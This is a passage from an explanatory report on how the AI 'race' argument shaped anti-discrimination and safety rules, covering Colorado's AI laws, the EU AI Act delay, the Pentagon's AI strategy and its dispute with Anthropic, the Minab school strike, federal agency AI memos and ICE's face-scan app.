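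People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. The preference held for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. It was stronger in the United States than in most other countries, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish reliably from chance. The Chinese result slightly supports the fear that China would be less willing to slow down, although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general.

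Participants in the experiment weren't told that a rival country might benefit, so their answers show what they want without that pressure. The questions also covered safety as a whole, so the results don't show how much people would give up to prevent bias, which Lundgren and Tallberg mention among the concerns about AI in policing.

None of these surveys reported a question about whether Americans would accept more discrimination in exchange for a lead over China. Pew came closest when it asked about inequality between countries, with 51% of respondents expecting AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% expecting it to narrow the gap. People who expect a wider gap may still want the United States to lead, and those who support "stricter rules" may be thinking of dangerous weapons or data theft rather than discrimination against tenants. A useful poll would ask whether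 people would accept a specific delay in exchange for a specific rule, such as a yearly bias audit of hiring software.

Voters also don't make most decisions about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. Legislators and executives mostly come from that group, so they may be more willing than the people they represent to give up a rule for the sake of the race.

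## Two anti-discrimination laws under competitive pressure: Colorado and the European Union

In 2024 Colorado and the European Union each adopted a law requiring companies to look for discrimination in AI systems that make decisions about people. Neither requirement has taken effect. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the EU's, and a week later Colorado repealed most of its law. Politicians cited the AI race or competitiveness in arguing against both laws. But both laws also had problems that had little to do with foreign rivals, and they might have been weakened or delayed anyway.

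### What Colorado first required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care and other important services. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

According to HR Dive, deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of modifying a system. The law excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from these two duties. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general, according to a summary for the New Mexico Legislature. Courts would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out all the specific duties.

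The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so existing law determined which disparities were illegal. The definition did not require equal results for every group. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

### Doubts from the start

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2024 but expressed "reservations". He warned that a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". In his signing statement, he also objected to judging AI by its results regardless of intent, almost a year before Trump's order against disparate impact. The National Law Review reported that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

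Weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, jointly promised to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) attributes the law's later postponement to this pressure. That August, Weiser called the law "really problematic". Lawmakers then moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, in a special session, without changing what it required.

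Businesses had complained about the cost of compliance and vague terms. The May 2025 letter also warned against driving "business away from our state", a worry about competition with other states more than with China. As with New York's audit rule, moving a head office elsewhere would not have helped much, because the law covered decisions about Colorado residents wherever the company was based. An employer could avoid the law only by hiring fewer people in Colorado or by not using AI to choose them.

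### A race "for supremacy"

Trump targeted Colorado's law on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order states that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

The order makes three complaints about state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, some states force developers to "embed ideological bias", and some regulate business outside their borders. The only state law it mentions is Colorado's, which it warns might make AI models produce false results to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order leaves out the word "unlawful", which comes just before that phrase in the law, and so makes the law sound like a ban on every disparity.

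A president can't displace a state law by executive order, so Trump used other kinds of pressure. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as the law allowed, some of the remaining money from a federal programme meant to bring fast internet to everyone. A state could therefore lose money for connecting poor or rural areas because it had tried to protect job applicants from biased software.

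Trump also asked advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the state government's own use of AI. The order did not list civil rights among the exemptions, although it left room for "other topics". A state could therefore have kept rules against bias in its own welfare system while losing similar rules for private landlords.

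### xAI goes to court

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the law would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says about subjects such as racial justice. It called this a violation of free speech, and also objected that the law was vague, reached beyond Colorado and allowed discrimination in favour of diversity. It quoted Polis and Weiser's own criticisms as support.

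The complaint accuses Colorado of putting its political preferences ahead of "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance". None of the constitutional claims depends on that premise, so a judge could accept or reject all of them whether or not the judge believes the United States is in a race.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department made an equal-protection argument, but it also linked the case to "the AI race" and mentioned barriers to both adoption and innovation. A rule on hiring software is most likely to slow adoption.

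On the day the department intervened, Colorado joined the other parties in asking the court to suspend the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. The order bars Weiser from even opening an investigation into violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. The injunction would block the law while the case continues. The order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 that spring.

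### The old duties and the new ones

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes most duties to look for discrimination but keeps the duties to tell people about automated decisions.

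| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | A "substantial factor" in the decision | More than a minor factor, and affects the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developer and deployer | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after major changes | Not required |
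| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, data, risks, and how they tested for discrimination | Uses, types of training data, known limits and risks |
| Notice that AI is in use | Before the decision | Before the decision, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons and the system's role | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
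| Correcting mistakes | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Suppose a Denver employer receives 2,000 applications and interviews the 100 people its software ranks highest. The software lowers the rank of applicants with gaps in employment, so an accountant with a three-year gap doesn't get an interview. This penalty hurts more women than men because more women take time off to care for children.

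Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to assess the software for discrimination before she applied. If it had compared the results for men and women, it might have found and removed the penalty. She could then have got an interview without ever knowing the software had been biased. If the employer had kept the penalty and rejected her, it would have had to tell her the main reasons and let her appeal.

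The 2026 law gives her few rights until she has been rejected. Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. If she asks, it must also give her the software's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used, provided the developer has supplied that information. She can correct the record if the software read her three-year gap as 13 years, but not if it read the gap correctly.

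She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The law requires the reviewer to look at the original evidence and not simply accept the software's output. However, the employer could argue that offering such a review to 1,900 rejected applicants isn't commercially reasonable.

If she suspects sex discrimination, she can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law. SB 26-189 makes one improvement to such suits by requiring the court to divide fault between the employer and the vendor. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. If the court awards her $100,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault, the vendor owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. But if the vendor goes bankrupt, she may collect only the employer's $40,000, unless existing law makes the two jointly liable.

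In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects this division of fault to encourage companies to keep testing. To prove they were careful, they may adopt "the very same measures" that lawmakers removed. That is plausible for a large employer that expects lawsuits. But the accountant would need to know how the software treated other women, and the new law doesn't require anyone to collect those figures.

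Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about whom the new law covers. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the law for exempting many industries, while Goodwin stresses that it removed an exemption for banks. Both are right. Health-care organisations are exempt from most disclosure duties except when making employment decisions, and insurers that follow a separate state law on algorithms count as compliant. The state gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, which includes only six months of its operation, and assumed the department would need less than half of one additional employee.

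### A suspended law and an unfinished case

SB 26-189 applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but the April court order still prevents Weiser from enforcing it. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) published draft rules on August 11 and accepted comments until October 26. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. If Weiser adopts them on January 1, the last day the law allows, xAI will have until January 29, and the judge may take much longer to decide.

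An employer that ignored the accountant in January would therefore be breaking a law that nobody could enforce, because she couldn't sue over the missing explanation herself and Weiser couldn't investigate. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which covers the case to mid-November 2026, shows no ruling on the constitutional claims. The only filing after April was an attorney's withdrawal in October.

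xAI may now have less to complain about. EPIC suggests that some or all of its claims could be moot, since the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity are gone. The new law also leaves out general chatbots if nobody markets them for important decisions and their terms forbid such use. xAI told the court that recruiters could use Grok to screen résumés. It might escape the law by forbidding them to do so.

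Federal officials kept targeting the old law after Colorado repealed it. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's July 2026 proposal on accuracy named the law. The America First Policy Institute, which supports preemption, wants a federal framework to distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". By that standard, most of SB 26-189 should survive because it is mainly about transparency.

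Congress has had trouble passing preemption. After the ten-year moratorium failed in July 2025, Republican leaders considered adding a version to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea shortly before Trump signed the December order. Despite the White House's March 2026 framework, there was still no federal AI law in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

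The elections of November 3, 2026 did not change state AI laws by themselves. Any bill the old Congress hasn't passed expires when the new one meets in January 2027, and supporters have to reintroduce it. Until Congress acts, the administration has to rely on lawsuits, conditions on federal money and agencies' readings of existing law.

### What Europe's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It treats AI as high-risk when companies or governments use it for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, university admissions, public benefits and policing. Developers, which the Act calls providers, have most of the duties:

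- **Data.** They must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used.
- **Feedback.** If a system keeps learning after its release, they must reduce the risk that biased results become the data for later decisions, as in the earlier example of police patrols.
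- **Oversight.** They must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice problems and override it.
- **Documentation.** They must manage risks throughout the system's life and be able to show regulators how they met the requirements.

Deployers must follow the instructions, assign trained people to supervise the system and disclose its use to applicants. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Most private employers don't have to make this assessment. For a large company, the fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

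The EU's duties differ from Colorado's first law mainly in who has to look for bias. Colorado required employers to check their own use of a system every year. The EU puts more of the work on the developer before the system goes on sale, which could delay a product but spares thousands of employers from repeating the same tests.

### The competitiveness case for delay

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's technology laws.

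Part of the argument was about Europe's position in the world. In a 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for some of Europe's weakness in technology. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen denied that Europe had lost the AI race and said global leadership was "still up for grabs". That July, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Draghi later also supported pausing the high-risk rules.

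The stronger argument was practical. The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards to fill in the details. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have complied. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they were far behind. The Commission then missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

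A start-up selling hiring software would have been most affected. It would have had to show that its data were "sufficiently representative" before anyone had agreed how to measure that. It might have paid consultants for tests and then had to repeat them when the standard appeared.

### What changed in May 2026

On May 7, 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on new start dates. Duties for hiring, credit and other stand-alone systems now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI inside regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

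The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were available, and no later than these dates. The negotiators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan for but keep the duties suspended even if the standards are ready early. Late standards therefore explain why the EU postponed the duties better than they explain the full length of the delay.

Some systems may be exempt for much longer than 16 months. The Act's high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool released in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable. Under the new one, its developer can keep selling it without complying as long as the design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply eventually, even if their design doesn't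 change.

The agreement also made one kind of bias testing easier. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. This protects people from discrimination, but it can also prevent a company from finding out whether its software rejects more Muslims than Christians. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. They had to show that other data would not work, and they had to protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

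The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but Parliament and the member governments restored the strict one. Employers will have a clearer right to check their software, but those that don't want to can put it off for another 16 months.

The Omnibus did not change the EU's ban on indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. If the accountant had applied for a job in Lyon, she could have argued that the penalty for employment gaps disadvantaged women, and the employer would have had to justify it. As in Colorado, she would have had difficulty finding out about the penalty.

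### What the race argument added

In Colorado, the order of events suggests that the race was not the main cause. Polis criticised the law in 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, four months before Trump's order. A working group that Polis had convened published a plan to replace it in March 2026, before xAI sued. The April court order also shows that the parties already expected a replacement.

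Goodwin links the rewrite to a wider concern about overregulation, citing Trump's efforts and the EU's delay as examples. The EU agreement came only a week before Polis signed the new law, so it can't have shaped the working group's plan, but Trump's order could have. In *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*, the Colorado General Assembly's staff told lawmakers that the order singled out their state. Legislators deciding how much of the old law to save knew that keeping a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could bring a federal lawsuit and cost the state money.

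The federal campaign probably made it harder to reach a compromise that kept the duty of care. Its effect on enforcement is easier to see, since the suspension followed directly from the lawsuit and now protects companies from the new law too. However, xAI could have sued without any help, and the race was not the only motive for the federal intervention. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), connects the intervention to Trump's order, but the Justice Department was also attacking disparate impact in areas unrelated to AI.

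Competition had a clearer role in Europe, because the Commission openly presented the Omnibus as a way to make European companies more competitive. In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause the Act, although it already knew that the standards were late. By November it had changed its mind. In between, Draghi and European companies kept pressing for relief, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and the standards fell further behind schedule. These causes overlap too much to measure separately, but the late standards would have justified some delay even without foreign competition.

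The EU continued to regulate other aspects of AI, much as the Trump administration made room for child safety rules. The agreement that postponed the bias duties also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers who worried about competition were still willing to restrict AI when the harm was easy to see and few companies would defend it.

### States that legislated anyway

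Goodwin found that Trump's efforts had "not slowed the rate of state lawmaking on AI". According to the National Law Review, Colorado passed three other AI laws in 2026, covering chatbots, health insurance decisions and the use of AI in psychotherapy. In January, Illinois began enforcing a ban on AI that causes employment discrimination.

Connecticut enacted an AI law in June. Mills reports that since October 1, employers there have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the decision. They must also disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. More detailed disclosure requirements for hiring tools take effect in October 2027. Like Colorado's second law, these rules do more to help people who already suspect discrimination than to prevent it.

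xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. Unlike Weiser, Minnesota's attorney general opposed the company's request to block the law. In September, the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The ruling shows that a state can keep enforcing an AI law while a leading developer challenges it, though it doesn't settle whether the law violates free speech.

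The duty to look for bias has had less success. Texas chose a narrower rule, in force since January 2026, that bans AI designed to discriminate and doesn't treat disparate impact alone as proof of intent. Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's first law, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025, almost nine months before Trump's order. Youngkin said the state would lose jobs and investment under the bill.

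## Speed and restraint in armed forces and government agencies

Colorado and the EU were deciding how strictly to regulate other people's use of AI, while armed forces and government agencies also have to decide how strictly to limit their own. A commander has better reasons than an employer to fear being slower than a rival, but the people harmed by a military or police system often can't sue, vote or go elsewhere.

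### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officers and officials an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He concluded that the military had to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend.

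Officials rarely put a race dynamic in writing so openly. The memo contains several orders that follow from it:

- **New models.** The armed forces must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- **Waivers.** A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" had to go.
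- **Contracts.** Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".
- **Measurement.** Officials must track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The unclassified memo doesn't ask anyone to track mistaken strikes or civilian deaths.

The board can't waive the laws of war or an act of Congress. But some important limits on military AI are only department policy, including Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. The White House has since told the department to update that directive, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

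The military case for speed is stronger than the commercial one. Success in combat depends on being faster than the opponent, so a force that takes ten minutes to find a missile launcher may lose to one that takes two, even if ten minutes was once good. Delay could also cost soldiers' lives. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* describes AI as a key determinant of military power. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues that the department has historically used too little AI. AI could also protect civilians, for instance by comparing an old target list with new satellite images.

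The need for speed in battle doesn't always justify faster testing. A targeting system that spends an extra month in tests will run just as fast once a war starts. Skipping that month helps only if war starts before the tests would have ended, or if rivals improve so quickly that a month matters.

Hegseth also wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion "have no place" in the department, and banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. This repeats the reasoning of Trump's "Preventing Woke AI" order. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethics among the "blockers" that the strategy would eliminate, but Hegseth discussed them in a separate passage, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

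The administration's view of work on bias had changed by 2026, and that explains the passage better than competition with China does. American officials already saw China as their main military rival in AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term, when the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them committed its staff to minimising unintended bias.

### Anthropic's two limits

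The "any lawful use" rule soon led to a fight with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a federal appeals court's account of the dispute.

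Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. By September the department said it no longer used Anthropic's products.

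The government argues that elected leaders and the laws they pass, not a supplier's terms of service, should determine how the armed forces fight. Michael also doubted that Claude would keep working in an operation that Anthropic disliked. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, though the company suggested this was a misunderstanding. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", but it does shape how each new version of Claude behaves.

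The main weakness of this argument is that the law may permit more than most voters realise. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. These records were once too bulky to use against millions of people at once, but AI can search and combine them cheaply. A limit on mass surveillance therefore mattered most where the law was weakest. Immigrants, political activists and others whom the authorities already watch closely had the most to gain from it.

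The courts have split, partly because the government relied on two different laws:

- **California.** On August 27, a federal judge set aside one designation. The judge found that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.
- **Washington.** On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national security tasks, Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported.

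The Washington majority held that a supplier can be a risk even with "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address sabotage and deceit, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

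The race with China played only an indirect role in this dispute. Hegseth demanded the contract term as part of a strategy for winning that race, but the two sides were mostly arguing about who controls a weapon after the government buys it. Competition between companies mattered more. OpenAI rushed to reach a deal with the Pentagon just before the Iran war began, reportedly without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. As with the two firms selling hiring software, a supplier that keeps a safeguard can lose the customer to one that doesn't. In this case the customer was the government, which could have required the safeguard from every supplier.

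### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform built by Palantir, helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude, which the Pentagon had not yet removed.

That day, missiles destroyed much of an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 children, and a UN mission counted 157. Weapons experts identified the missile in a video of the attack as an American Tomahawk, and several independent investigations concluded that the United States was responsible. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound and had once been part of it, but satellite images show a wall between them by October 2016.

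The Pentagon has not published its findings or formally accepted responsibility. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Explanations of the mistake come mainly from unnamed officials, and officials under investigation may have reasons to blame software or each other. The New York Times reported in March that military investigators thought the target coordinates were out of date. CNN reported in July that users had ignored warnings about this from intelligence systems. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also described gaps in information, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI, and reported that Trump had asked for an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to compile targets.

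Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, Amodei said Anthropic didn't know whether Claude played any part in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed.

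These statements could all be true, because a program can correctly process a ten-year-old record and a person can approve the result without checking it. Amodei also said such a use would not have broken Anthropic's rules, since a human still decided to fire. Even if Anthropic had won its dispute with Hegseth outright, its two limits would not have protected the children in Minab.

Careful checking of 1,000 targets was possible with enough people. At ten minutes per target, comparing them with recent images would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. But Hegseth had begun cutting the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme in 2025, well before the AI memo, as part of a drive to make the armed forces more "lethal". An inspector general later found that the military no longer had the staff or tools to comply with two laws on civilian casualties.

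The strike therefore doesn't clearly show that the AI race killed these children. The haste that officials described to Bloomberg came from the timetable of a war with Iran, and the cuts came from a general view of how soldiers should fight. AI may have made both more dangerous by producing targets faster than the remaining staff could check them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and Iran was still attacking American forces nine months later.

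### Who pays for a mistake

Caution can also lead to deaths. If a targeting system spends too long in testing, American soldiers may die in an attack it could have prevented. Their families receive benefits, and voters will hear about the deaths. Hegseth has good reason to take them seriously.

The families in Minab have almost no legal remedy. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, Americans can seek damages for many government mistakes, but not for wartime combat or injuries abroad. Another law lets the military pay foreigners for accidents such as car crashes, but not for combat. Commanders can offer condolence payments, but nobody can compel them to, and they are unlikely to pay families in an enemy country during a war. American courts have also blocked suits against contractors over their part in combat.

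The families are left with political pressure. In March, 46 senators demanded answers, including about the use of AI. In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited the strike in an attempt to impeach Hegseth. Neither step gives the families a right to see the evidence. They have no remedy they can start themselves, whereas a rejected job applicant in Colorado has at least weak ones.

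### Two sets of rules for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have less reason to hurry, because a foreign army doesn't gain an advantage if a benefits office spends another month testing its software. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how these agencies use AI. It issued memo M-24-10 under President Biden in March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 under President Trump in April 2025. Neither memo covers national security systems such as Maven.

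| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI, a similar but single category |
| Before use | Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Testing, impact assessment and independent review |
| Discrimination | Check for disparities between demographic groups, reduce harmful ones and keep monitoring | Consider civil rights in the impact assessment; no separate test for disparities |
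| People affected | Consult them, including underserved communities | Seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate |
| After a harmful decision | Notice where practicable, human review and a remedy | Human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency's chief AI officer, who can also exempt small pilot projects |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

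M-25-21 keeps more safeguards than Trump's speeches about regulation suggest. Both memos require safeguards when a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety. The chief AI officer may waive a safeguard only after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB. However, the White House said in 2025 that these officers should be "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who decides whether to waive a safeguard is now also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI.

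The biggest loss in the change from M-24-10 to M-25-21 is the separate test for discrimination. Suppose a benefits agency uses a fraud detector that wrongly flags 2% of claimants overall, but 1% of white claimants and 5% of Black claimants. An ordinary accuracy test would show only the 2%. M-24-10 required the agency to look for the gap, but under M-25-21 it could meet the testing requirement without comparing the groups, unless someone raised the question in the impact assessment.

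The race was part of the reason for this change, since Trump's January 2025 order on "global AI dominance" also told OMB to revise M-24-10 within 60 days. But OMB kept impact assessments and independent reviews, which take much longer than splitting existing test results by group. If speed had been the only aim, cutting those would have made more sense. The administration's opposition to equity programmes and disparate impact explains the choice better.

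Agencies must also publish yearly lists of their AI systems. They reported 2,133 uses for 2024, of which 351 affected rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement, listed 158 active uses in December 2024 and more than 200 in January 2026. The lists show that a system exists and whether the agency has assessed it, but they rarely include results that an outsider could check.

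### Face scans in immigration enforcement

The January 2026 list included Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use in the street. An agent photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and the app searches government databases for the person's name and immigration status. ICE began using it in May 2025. Eight months later, the agency reported that it had not finished the impact assessment or its plans for monitoring the app.

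The change of memo helps explain how that could happen. The deadline in M-24-10 had already passed, so under that memo ICE would have needed an assessment, a test for disparities or a waiver before it first used the app. M-25-21 gave agencies another year to comply, and ICE introduced the app during that year.

DHS says the app helps agents identify people accurately and returns a name only when it finds a close match. Agents often meet people who carry no documents or give false names, and a correct match could quickly clear a citizen who would otherwise spend hours in custody. The administration also has a legal duty to enforce immigration law, and many people voted for Trump because he promised stricter enforcement.

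Civil rights groups object to both the app's errors and how agents choose whom to scan. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that had barred agents in Los Angeles from stopping people solely because of their apparent ethnicity, language, location or type of work. If agents stop more Latinos, they will scan more Latino citizens, even if the app is equally accurate for everyone. The app may also be less accurate for some groups. In 2019, federal testers found that many face-recognition programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, although the best programs had much smaller gaps.

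A low error rate can still affect many people. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. If it named the wrong person once in every 1,000 scans, it would have made about 100 mistakes. 404 Media reported that agents scanned a detained woman in Oregon twice and got two different names. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told his committee that a match was "definitive" and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. According to an internal DHS document that 404 Media published, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

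Errors can also begin inside the agency. NBC News reported in January 2026 that ICE had used an AI tool to sort applicants while trying to hire 10,000 new officers. The tool was supposed to send people with police experience to a shorter training course. It also selected people whose résumés contained "officer" in titles such as "compliance officer", so ICE sent some recruits to field offices without enough training. ICE found the mistake and began retraining them, but their lack of training had also put at risk anyone they arrested in the meantime.

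In both cases, ICE was hurrying to meet the administration's targets for arrests and hiring, not because of China. It would have had the same targets if no other country were developing AI.

A citizen whom ICE wrongly detains can ask a judge for release and later claim damages from the government. Suing the individual agents has been almost impossible since a 2022 Supreme Court decision. An immigrant facing deportation has no right to a lawyer at public expense and may leave the country before anyone examines the match. Both could complain to the DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which Congress created to investigate such cases. But in March 2025 the department dismissed nearly all of the office's staff, and a spokesperson said the office had "obstructed immigration enforcement". After advocacy groups sued, the department said the office would continue its legally required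 work, but with far fewer people.
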